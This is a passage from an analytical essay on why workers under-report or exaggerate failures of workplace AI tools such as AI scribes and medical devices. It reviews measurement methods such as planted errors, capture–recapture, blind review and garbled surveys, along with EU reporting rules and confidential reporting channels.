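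In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 594 concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose meter that people use at home with an app. The meter accounted for 275 reports, and most of its users are presumably patients with no job at stake. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products are worse than others, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

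Many of the reports were incomplete, more often than reports about medical devices in general:

| Information | Missing, AI devices | Missing, devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper gives the second figure for AI devices as 73%, but its own counts (610 of 943) come to 65%. Either way, nobody can tell from these reports what share began with a nurse or a technician.

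The reports also have to be classed as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Only two were classed as deaths, and in both the caller gave no reason to think the device was to blame. Other failures fit none of these categories. An AI system can become less accurate as a hospital's patients change, or work worse for one group of patients than another. A nurse can report a single wrong result, but these failures show up only when someone compares results for hundreds of patients.

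Reports about AI are hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the standard names for medical devices include no codes for AI, so researchers have to screen reports by hand. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, found that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have regulators that publish searchable safety records. Australia's database has no search term for AI, so the team planned to search for "software" and sort the results themselves. The British records are notices of what manufacturers did to correct a problem, so a fault that staff reported may never appear there if the manufacturer did not act on it.

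### Hospital reports that mention AI

Hospital staff see failures more directly than manufacturers do, so their incident reports should be a better source. Pennsylvania's healthcare facilities send more than 300,000 safety reports a year to a state system. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) looked for AI in a limited sample of these reports and found very few in which it had caused or contributed to a problem. In most of the reports that mentioned AI, it had helped, for example by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. In one exception, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were reportedly slow to identify an urgent finding.

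The Authority does not conclude that AI failures are rare. A nurse may not know that a device uses AI, or may describe the problem without mentioning AI. If a doctor follows a bad recommendation, the mistake may go unnoticed until much later. The Authority now asks staff to write "AI" in the report and name the product.

A lack of reports can also mean that nobody has noticed a failure. The Authority describes a nurse who found that her pager had stopped receiving alarms from patients' heart monitors. Pagers had failed throughout the hospital, but no other unit had reported it because none had noticed. The pagers did not use AI, but staff could just as easily miss that an AI system had silently stopped flagging urgent cases.

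Some hospitals have added a box to their incident forms for staff to tick if AI was involved. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a US hospital group with such a box, who calls it "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else for the problem. Ratwani also described simulations in which 75% of doctors missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient. The doctors who missed it could not have reported it, even if they felt safe doing so.

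Managers don't know how often AI fails either. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. ECRI points out that no central system tracks such errors in healthcare. Its own confidential reporting network has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972 and began accepting reports about AI in 2026. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found, which many hospital reporting systems don't do.

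Even a prompt and honest report may be too thin to act on. *AI Morbidity and Mortality (2026)* lists what an investigator should establish about a clinical AI failure, including:

- what the hospital had approved the tool for, and how staff were using it;
- which version and settings were active;
- whether logs of the prompts, outputs and user actions exist;
- whether existing checks should have caught the failure.

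A failure report needs the software's version number, because without it developers can't tell whether they have already fixed the fault. Software changes often. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 45% of AI devices for radiology had received updates. A nurse is unlikely to know the version, so the hospital has to get it from the system's logs.

### Workplace incidents in the news

The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI. Anyone can submit an incident with sources, which are mostly news stories, and editors review each submission. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out the workplace incidents among all 1,256 in the database up to November 2025. The model found 286, or 23%. Its choices matched the researchers' own well on a test sample of 100 incidents.

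The researchers then matched 214 of these incidents to particular job tasks, such as analysing employment data, and asked people who knew the tasks what traits an AI system should have when doing them. In 179 incidents (84%), the language model attributed the incident to a trait that workers did not want. For example, lawyers wanted a practical system and got an imaginative one that made up court cases.

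This is weaker evidence of bad design than it sounds. The most common mismatch, found in 59% of the tasks that had any, was that workers wanted a "precise" system but had a "basic" one. Almost any wrong answer could count as a lack of precision. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute about three-quarters of the mismatches to developers, but they base this on the general preferences of 197 surveyed developers, who had not necessarily built any of the systems involved.

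The study shows which workplace failures become public. Invented court cases are prominent, probably because judges and opposing lawyers read court filings and can check whether a case exists. For example, a South African legal team submitted non-existent cases in an urgent filing after using a tool supposedly trained on South African law. That failure could become public without anyone on the team reporting the tool. Newspapers are unlikely to write about the wrong addresses that agents at the Chinese power company corrected. A database built from news stories will therefore contain few near misses and few of the small failures that only frontline workers see.

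Trends in the database are also hard to interpret. Recorded incidents involving generative AI have increased since 2022, when the technology began to spread. The increase is probably real, but journalists also became more interested in the subject, and lawyers' use of invented citations became easier to recognise after the first case.

### What a count leaves out

Suppose that hospitals file 300 reports about an AI device they used three million times and 30 reports about another they used 30,000 times. The second device has fewer reports, but its rate is ten times as high, at one report per 1,000 uses compared with one per 10,000. Researchers can't compare such rates using the FDA's database, which doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, or using the AI Incident Database.

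A US hospital system's records of its AI scribes show that knowing the number of uses is still not enough. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 appointments for which 470 physicians used a scribe made by Abridge. The physicians could comment on each draft in the app, and did so for 467 drafts, or 0.93%.

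The researchers removed those of these comments that were not about safety, which left 390. The largest group, 72 comments, described wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Others said that the scribe had invented a diagnosis or attributed a remark to the wrong person.

If each of the 390 comments identified one faulty draft, and 1% of all drafts were faulty, the physicians reported 78% of the faulty drafts. If 10% were faulty, they reported 8%. The comments alone therefore can't show whether the physicians reported most of the scribe's errors or hardly any.

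The comments also came from only 55 of the 470 physicians, and one of them sent 151, almost a third of the total. The complaints about sleep medicine all seem to have come from a single specialist who was especially willing to comment. A manager who saw only the totals might conclude that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine.

Fear of replacement is unlikely to explain why the physicians reported so little. They had chosen to use the scribe, and it took over only their note-taking. Dai and colleagues suggest that physicians may correct errors without reporting them, as the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed did with other problems.

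An audit can give a failure rate because reviewers check outputs whether or not anyone has complained. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an audit at 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits in which clinicians had used a language model. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, so even an accurate count of bad outputs does not measure how much harm they did.

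Clinical studies rarely provide such figures. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that advises family doctors and other primary-care staff. Only two had specified in advance which safety outcomes they would measure, and none reported how often clinicians overrode the AI's advice.

These records alone can't show whether fear changes reporting, because they don't include how secure the reporter's job was. If reports about an AI system fall by half after a hospital announces job cuts, staff may have become afraid to report, but the system may also have improved, or the hospital may be using it less. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often the system really failed and who expected to lose their job.

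### Complaints from clinicians and data workers

Individual cases can include what the databases omit, such as what the worker stood to lose. But often only one side's account is available.

Clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, complained that Abridge's AI scribe often produced inaccurate notes that they had to correct, according to OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026). The source is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is more useful as a lead than as proof. It gives no error rate, includes no reply from Kaiser or Abridge, and does not mention whether the clinicians were worried about their jobs.

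Independent evidence makes the complaint plausible. The physicians in Dai and colleagues' study used the same company's scribe at a different hospital system and described similar errors. Ratwani said MedStar found several errors in each appointment when it evaluated AI scribes. But some physicians in a wider survey by Dai and colleagues, most of whom used other companies' scribes, said their notes needed little editing. The Kaiser clinicians were probably right that the scribe makes mistakes, but its error rate at Kaiser is unknown.

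Data workers, who are paid to rate and correct AI outputs, have a more obvious reason to fear replacement. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union study by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 36% believed they were training AI to do their own jobs. Many workers described conditions that would make their reports less reliable even if they had no fear of replacement. Among the 69% whose tasks had a target time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Most respondents also said their employers regularly gave them tasks for which they had too little training.

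Some projects paid workers for finding failures. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that hires people to train AI, described having two hours to make an AI system "break" and said that anyone who didn't succeed earned nothing. Like a bonus for each error found, this rule tempts workers to report doubtful failures as real. The temptation grows as the system improves, because honest workers go unpaid more often.

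Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the consulting firm Accenture who works on projects for Google, said that her team's writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day answering the client's complaints about errors. The client wanted proof that its AI tool had introduced the errors, so the writers had to search old versions of the text. They then had to fix the errors regardless of who was to blame. Under such a rule, reporting a failure takes hours, even if the writer may be able to correct it quietly in a minute.

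These are the workers' own accounts, and the study can't show how common such experiences are. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The union also wants better pay and conditions for data workers, which is a good reason to check its claims. Platforms have records of how long tasks take and whom they paid, and the version history that Kirk's team searched would show where an error came from. Manufacturers also have an interest when they report on their own devices, but that is no reason to discard the FDA's database. Similarly, the union's stake in the Commonwealth Bank dispute did not make its complaint wrong.

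Neither case shows that fear of replacement changed what anyone reported. One data worker described having to stay silent or risk dismissal, but this concerned distressing content, not AI errors. The Kaiser clinicians spoke up, but it is unclear whether they feared being replaced. People who noticed a failure and told nobody are also unlikely to appear in a news story, so a collection of public cases will overrepresent workers who complained.

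### When the law requires a report

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require some employers to report AI failures. It applies to organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. These organisations must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information to the provider, usually the company that developed it. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

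An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report it to the authorities, and less time in the most serious cases. A near miss does not count as a serious incident, though it could reveal a risk that the employer has to report. The airline's assistant would probably not be a high-risk system, so these duties would not cover the wrong refund rule.

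As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Commission has proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties may therefore not yet bind an employer in December 2026.

Once they do apply, they will still depend on frontline workers. Suppose a recruitment clerk notices that an AI system rejects almost every applicant who has taken parental leave. This could be unlawful discrimination and therefore a serious incident. But the employer can't inform anyone of an incident it hasn't identified, and the clerk may be the only person who reads the rejected applications. If the clerk fears that the system will soon take over the rest of the job, the clerk has the same reasons to keep quiet as the airline agent. The Act requires employers to keep the system's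 logs for at least six months. These logs would help an employer check the clerk's report, but someone first has to give the employer a reason to look at them.

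## Measuring what goes unreported and what is exaggerated

An employer that knows only how many reports its workers file can't tell how many failures they missed, kept to themselves or made up. To tell these apart, it needs information that doesn't depend on workers' willingness to report. Airport security, software inspection and harassment research each have ways to get it.

### Planting known errors

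Suppose the airline seeds 100 wrong answers among the assistant's real answers, and the agents report 30 of them. If agents treat real failures the same way, they report 30% of those too. This figure is the detection rate multiplied by the reporting rate. If the agents also correctly reported 60 real failures that month, the assistant probably made about 60 / 0.3 = 200 errors. But with only 100 seeded failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 40%, which would mean about 150 to 275 errors.

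To find out whether agents miss the other 70% or keep quiet about them, the airline can run a separate test with nothing at stake. It pays agents to mark every wrong answer in a batch of old transcripts with the same kinds of errors, records no names, and sends nothing to the developers. If agents mark half of the errors, the detection rate is 0.5 and the reporting rate is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. But people who know they are taking a test may look harder than they do with a caller waiting. If agents notice only 40% of errors on calls, their reporting rate is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and the test overstates how much they withhold.

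Asking workers how many AI errors they notice is a poor substitute for testing how many they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident while missing these defects, and some misread evidence that something was wrong.

Correcting an error can also show that a person noticed it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the claim, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. If an agent gives the right refund rule on a recorded call while the assistant displays the wrong one, the agent probably noticed the error. But an agent who knows the rule by heart may not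 have looked at the screen.

The planted errors have to be real errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts rated teaching videos with the help of AI scores, some of which the researchers had secretly changed. The researchers discarded 8 of the 34 changed scores, in some cases because the right score was unclear. If an agent doesn't report a planted answer that is arguably correct, they haven't missed or hidden an error.

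*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for companies that develop AI, namely the share of planted flaws that both their AI monitors and their staff miss.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have used seeded failures for years. Their screening machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of some passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the fake image disappears and the screener examines the bag again.

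*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport aimed to put a fake in 2.9% of bags. It also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item for each standard deviation increase in the share of fakes found. But they found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the fakes, so the projections overstated how well screeners would detect a real threat.

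Unrealistic images may be part of the reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged 600 of the images, and 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb lying in a tray with only a jacket. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

The problem would be worse in a call centre where agents want to hide real failures. Suppose agents recognise 34 of 100 planted errors as fake and report all of them to look diligent, but report only 30% of the rest. The airline would see 54 reports and conclude that the agents report 54% of failures, when the true figure is 30%. Screeners don't have this motive to hide what they find, since finding weapons is their job and reporting a real gun doesn't put that job at risk. The airport results therefore show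 that seeding can measure how often people notice problems, but not that it can measure how often they fail to report the problems they notice.

Seeding can also change what it measures. People are more likely to miss rare things, and the fake weapons are partly meant to make threats less rare. If the airline planted errors in 2.9% of 10,000 replies, it would add 290 wrong answers to the assistant's own 200. Agents would probably become more alert, and might think the assistant was worse than it is. A lower rate, such as 50 planted errors a month, would disturb their work less but take longer to give a precise estimate.

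Measuring individual agents would take much longer still. Buser and colleagues found that the airport needed about 100 projections per screener to distinguish better from worse screeners with the minimum reliability that psychologists recommend, and several hundred to make decisions with consequences for the screener. Even with 290 planted errors a month, each of the airline's 100 agents would see only about three a month, so it would take almost three years for each agent to see 100. The method is therefore better suited to measuring the whole call centre.

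That may also make it easier for agents to accept. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few fakes must retrain, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017), an observational study of work at an Italian airport, found that a change to the projection system had unforeseen effects that could increase workers' resistance. Agents who already fear replacement might see planted errors as a trap, especially if they discover the practice themselves rather than hearing about it from the airline. Buser and colleagues' screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, but not which bags contained fakes.

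Planting errors is riskier for the airline than for the airport. An agent who misses a planted refund rule may read it to a real customer, whereas a fake gun is harmless even if a screener misses it. The airline could instead have testers pose as customers, as in covert tests. A hospital should plant wrong doses only in simulated records. Employers also have to keep a hidden list of planted errors so that developers don't try to fix them and managers don't count them as the assistant's own mistakes.

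### Comparing two lists of failures

Capture–recapture, which Kreshpaj and colleagues used on Swedish injury registers, needs no planted errors. Suppose agents report 60 true failures in a month and an independent audit finds 50. If 15 failures are on both lists, the agents reported 15 / 50 = 30% of the failures that the audit found. If they reported the same share of all failures, the total is

60 × 50 / 15 = 200

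The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different failures, so about 105 are on neither. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total to 193, with a margin of error from about 130 to 260.

Ecologists use the method to count animals. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's findings as a separate list.

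The estimate is too low if both lists tend to contain the same obvious errors. Suppose that 100 of the 200 failures are obvious and 100 are subtle:

| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Agents report | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Audit finds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| On both lists | 20 | 1 | 21 |

The lists are independent within each group. For example, the agents report half of all the obvious failures and half of the 40 obvious failures that the audit finds. But the overall estimate is 60 × 50 / 21, or about 143, which leaves out more than a quarter of the failures. The estimate is also too low if the auditors fear for their own jobs and avoid the same awkward subjects as the agents.

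Some errors may escape every reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. A call-centre audit could similarly miss answers that are correct but leave out an important condition, such as the deadline for claiming a refund.

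Nothing in the result shows when this has gone wrong. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, using a separate ledger that contained the true number. In a live test, the method's 95% interval included the true number in 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 that the study had set aside because of data problems. But in simulations where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third record also missed, the interval included the true number only 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no reason to distrust it.

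The best protection is to choose the audited outputs at random, so that a subtle failure is as likely to be audited as an obvious one. Suppose auditors check a random 2,500 of the 10,000 answers and find all 50 failures among them. The airline can then estimate the total without capture–recapture by multiplying 50 by four, which gives 200. It can use the overlap between the audit and the agents' reports to estimate what share of failures the agents report.

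Measuring what goes unreported and what is exaggerated requires auditors who find every error in their sample, which takes time. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted clinic notes for four types of error, including omissions and invented details. If the people who rate the outputs also file the reports, the audit is not independent of the reports, because they will probably overlook the same errors both times.

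Auditors also have to match reports to failures correctly. A report that "the assistant got a refund wrong" could refer to any of a dozen calls. If vague reports make auditors miss three of the 15 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 250. Fear may therefore distort the estimate by making reports vaguer, even if agents file just as many. Recording the call number with each report would largely solve this.

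False reports have a similar effect, because they lengthen the agents' list without adding any matches. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the "ghost" animals that ecologists create when they misread a genetic sample and count one animal as two. If the airline includes 10 false reports with the 60 true ones, it will estimate 70 × 50 / 15, or about 233 failures. The airline has to remove false reports before making the estimate, because a wave of them could convince it that its agents are hiding more failures than before.

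### Checking reports without knowing who sent them

Reviewers can estimate what share of reports are false by comparing a random sample of reports with the outputs they describe. Suppose a company with ten call centres receives 790 reports in a month. Reviewers check 100 and find that 62 describe answers that were correct. About 490 of the 790 reports are then false, with a margin of error of roughly 75 either way. If the assistants gave 98,000 correct answers that month, the false-report rate, meaning the share of correct answers reported as failures, is about 0.5%.

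Reviewers should not know who filed a report or whether that person's site is facing job cuts. A reviewer who expects frightened agents to exaggerate may dismiss a borderline report from them and accept the same report from someone else. It also helps to hide which answers agents reported, which the company can do by mixing them with answers nobody complained about and having reviewers mark each one as right or wrong. Two reviewers with different interests should judge each answer, because someone on the team that built the assistant may be inclined to call everything right and a former agent may be inclined to do the opposite.

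Reviewers can measure exaggeration in the same way. In the clinic-note pilot, physicians scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. If agents score their reported failures at 4 on average and blind reviewers score the same failures at 3, the one-point gap may simply be because agents have to deal with the angry callers. A gap that widens after an announcement of job cuts would be better evidence that fear is involved.

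Blind review can't show why a report is false, such as whether an agent misremembered the refund rule or invented a complaint. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In the emergency-department study, auditors found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Physicians writing by hand had left out the same details in 58% of their own notes, so those details may not have mattered much.

Blind review covers only what people reported, so it works best alongside seeding. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses both to test an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. People checked all 316 possible mistakes the system flagged in 60 papers to see how many were real, and the researchers inserted 90 errors into other papers to see how many it would catch. An employer could evaluate its agents' reports in the same way.

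### Questions that protect the person who answers

These methods can show that agents leave failures unreported, but not which agents do so knowingly. The airline could ask agents, "Last month, did you see the assistant give a wrong answer and not report it?" An agent who fears for their job will probably say no. Survey researchers have developed several ways to make it safer to answer yes honestly.

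In a list experiment, half of the agents see four harmless statements, such as "I worked a weekend shift last month", and say only how many are true for them. The other half see the same four plus "I saw a wrong answer and did not report it". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.2, about 30% of agents stayed silent about a failure. Nobody learns which statements are true for an agent unless all or none are. But the harmless statements add a lot of noise. With 500 agents in each group, the margin of error would typically be about 12 percentage points, so the method is of little use in a call centre with 100 agents.

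Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to hide each person's answer. Agents are asked whether they have stayed silent about a failure. Each privately rolls a die, says yes on a 1 or 2 whatever the truth, and answers honestly on any other number. If 10% of agents have stayed silent, 40% will say yes, about 33% because of the die and about 7% because they answered honestly. The airline can calculate the 10% from the 40%, but can't tell whether any particular agent who said yes has stayed silent.

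Nobody else sees the die, so a cautious agent who rolls a 1 may say no anyway. If a quarter of those who should say yes because of their roll do this, only 32% of all agents say yes, and the formula gives an impossible estimate of −2.5%. These false noes also make a yes more incriminating for everyone else, so more people stop saying it. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that in an organisation where people fear retaliation, randomised response is strategically no different from asking directly. List experiments have the same weakness, because a manager can press staff to give low numbers.

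Their alternative, hard garbling, takes the chance element out of workers' hands. The survey software records every yes as a yes, and changes a fixed share of the noes to yes. With 20% garbling, if 10% of agents say yes, the software also changes a fifth of the other 90%, so the airline sees 28%. It recovers the true figure by subtracting the garbling rate and dividing by the share of answers that the software leaves alone:

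(0.28 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.10

Only 10 of every 28 recorded yeses are real, so a manager who got hold of the data would usually be wrong to blame someone for a yes. This protection remains even if every other agent says no, a situation in which randomised response fails.

### The garment-factory experiment

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling in a large Bangladeshi clothing company. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two plants and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly chose which workers to ask directly and which to ask with 20% garbling. They analysed 2,143 of the interviews and excluded the rest, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers.

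| | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The increases are estimates of how much workers' own answers changed, excluding the yeses that the software added. Each has a margin of error of two to three points, so the relative increases are much less precise than they look. Two other attempts to reassure workers, chatting with them first and not asking which team they were in, had no clear effect overall.

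Garbling is harder to explain than a direct question, and the workers had an average of fewer than seven years of schooling. Interviewers tested whether workers understood it, and 8.8% got at least one of two questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of these workers' answers as no, the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Workers might also have responded to the interviewer's general assurance that it was "safe to report an issue". But garbling made no difference to how workers answered a later sensitive question about leave requests, which interviewers asked everyone directly. The researchers accept that this doesn't rule out an effect of the assurance, and suggest comparing direct questions with a version of garbling that uses the same wording but guarantees only one yes in a hundred answers. If workers still reported more under that version, they would probably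 be responding to the reassurance and not to the amount of protection. Boudreau (2026) registered a trial of different garbling rates, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, with a target of 5,377 workers, but has not posted results.

Garbling can work in a small group if the software controls the amount of noise exactly. If it changes each "no" to "yes" independently with a 20% chance, the noise alone gives an estimate from 100 agents a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If it instead picks exactly 20 agents in advance and records a "yes" for them whatever they answer, the margin falls to about three points, but the agents are slightly less protected if the data leak.

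Boudreau and colleagues assumed that nobody falsely accuses a supervisor, because accusers face stigma and the company took no action against individual supervisors. Workers with enough schooling to become supervisors might gain from a false accusation, but the researchers found no sign that these workers accounted for the results. The assumption is weaker for AI failures, because an agent who wants the assistant removed has a reason to claim that it fails often, and garbling also protects agents who falsely answer yes. The airline should therefore compare the answers with an audit before using them to judge how well the assistant works.

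Garbling also doesn't give developers the detail they need to fix a failure. They can't learn from a recorded yes that the assistant has the wrong bereavement rule. If the interviewer asked for details, only agents who had really said yes could give them, and the protection would disappear. Boudreau and colleagues ran into this limit when they asked workers who reported harassment directly whether they had also used the company's complaint channels. They could not ask this of workers whose answers the software had garbled.

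The airline can still use the garbled answers to decide which calls to audit. If they suggest that 30% of agents on the refunds desk withhold failures, compared with 5% on the baggage desk, it can audit more refund calls. It should not discipline anyone because of a recorded yes, since the software would have added about a third of the yeses even on the refunds desk.

### Before and after a layoff announcement

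These estimates alone don't show whether fear is the cause. If agents report 30% of failures, they may be afraid, busy or convinced that nobody reads the reports. To isolate fear, researchers could take the same measurements before and after a company announces job cuts, both at sites that will lose jobs and at sites that won't. Guaranteeing job security at random, as described earlier, would give stronger evidence, but few companies may be willing to do that, whereas they announce layoffs anyway.

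Suppose the airline has been planting errors, testing detection and reviewing reports at all its sites for several months when it announces the cuts. The results might look like this:

| | Affected sites, before | Affected sites, after | Other sites, before | Other sites, after | Difference in the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors reported | 30% | 18% | 30% | 27% | −9 points |
| Errors noticed in the separate test | 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% | −5 points |
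| Reporting rate | 60% | 40% | 60% | 54% | −14 points |
| False-report rate | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | +0.2 points |

The reporting rate is the first row divided by the second. It falls by 20 points at the affected sites and by 6 at the others, perhaps because a busy season left everyone less time to report. The announcement would then account for the remaining 14 points. In this invented example, the announcement also makes agents less attentive and triples their false reports, but a manager who only counted reports would notice little of this.

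To have an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point difference in the first row, the airline would need about 740 planted errors in each group of sites, both before and after the announcement. It would need more if some agents report nearly everything and others nearly nothing.

The comparison assumes that reporting would have changed equally at both groups of sites without the announcement. That could be wrong if the airline cuts jobs where the assistant works best, or updates the assistant at some sites and not others. Agents at the other sites may also fear that they are next, which would make the study underestimate the effect of fear. If the most outspoken agents leave first, reporting will fall even if those who stay are no more cautious than before, so researchers should follow the same agents throughout. They would need to give each agent a code that the airline can't trace to a name,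 because agents would report planted errors to protect their jobs if they thought the results would decide who stays.

Job cuts also make people angry and overworked, and raise fears that have nothing to do with AI. Researchers could partly separate these effects from those of fearing replacement by AI by comparing sites where the airline cuts jobs because of the assistant with sites where it cuts them because it is dropping routes. Agents at both would fear losing their jobs, but only those at the first would have reason to think a better assistant puts them at greater risk.

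## Designing channels that workers at risk will use truthfully

An employer that finds its workers hiding failures or inventing them can try to change what they gain or lose by reporting. In the earlier example, a fearful agent valued a repaired refund rule at two days' pay and a delay to the assistant's rollout at four. But the agent also expected to lose five days' pay by looking bad and three by helping to improve a replacement. This table shows the agent's net gain when the airline removes some of these consequences:

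| | Report of a real failure | Complaint about a sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named reports, nothing changed | 2 + 4 − 5 − 3 = −2 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Nobody can hold a report against the agent | 2 + 4 − 3 = +3 | +4 |
| Reports have no effect on the rollout | 2 − 5 − 3 = −6 | −5 |
| Both of these changes | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Both, plus two days' pay for each confirmed failure | 2 − 3 + 2 = +1 | 0 |
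| The agent's job is safe | 2 − 1 = +1 | −1 |

These numbers are also invented. With protection from blame alone, the agent still finds a false report more attractive than a real one. Job security is the only change here that, on its own, gives the agent reason to report real failures and not to invent any. An airline that can't offer it has to combine several weaker measures.

### Keeping reports out of appraisals and job cuts

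A supervisor often writes an agent's appraisal and may help choose who leaves when the airline cuts jobs. If the same supervisor receives the failure reports, agents can't tell whether the supervisor will keep a promise to ignore the reports in these decisions. On Life With Machines' *AI Anonymous Tipline*, a website that collects workers' stories, one contributor alleges that some people lost part of their bonus for criticising AI on the company's chat. Nobody can check an anonymous anecdote, but agents who hear such stories may believe them.

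The airline can make its promise easier to check by sending reports to someone outside the agents' chain of command. Before any job cuts, it can publish the criteria for choosing who leaves and have people who have never seen the reports apply those criteria. The criteria should not include a score for enthusiasm about AI, because that would let the reports indirectly affect who is chosen.

Whoever holds the reporters' names can then compare them with the list of dismissals. If 30 of the 100 agents have filed reports and the airline dismisses 20 people, about six of the 20 should be reporters. Twelve would be very unlikely by chance, though there could still be an innocent reason. For example, the airline may be closing the refunds desk, where most of the reports come from.

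### Confidential intake and immunity

US railroads have tried to reassure workers by having them report to an outside party. The railroads' regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, began piloting its Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007, partly modeled on the one for pilots. A train driver who makes a mistake or notices a hazard sends a report to a third party, such as NASA, which removes the names and passes it to a review team of union members, managers and a federal inspector. The team looks for causes and recommends changes for the railroad to make.

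Some mistakes can't be kept confidential. If a train runs through a misaligned switch and damages it, the railroad will probably find out who was driving. The driver can still avoid discipline by promptly telling management and filing a report. NASA explains that each railroad's agreement with the regulator and the unions sets the exact conditions.

The call centre would need both kinds of protection. Because it records calls, a report that includes the call number identifies the agent. The third party could ask the assistant the same question again and send developers the new wrong answer, which contains no trace of the original call. This should work for the refund rule, which the assistant gets wrong repeatedly, but not for errors it made only once. For those, the airline could promise immunity to any agent who reports one by the end of the next shift, unless the agent knowingly misled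 the caller.

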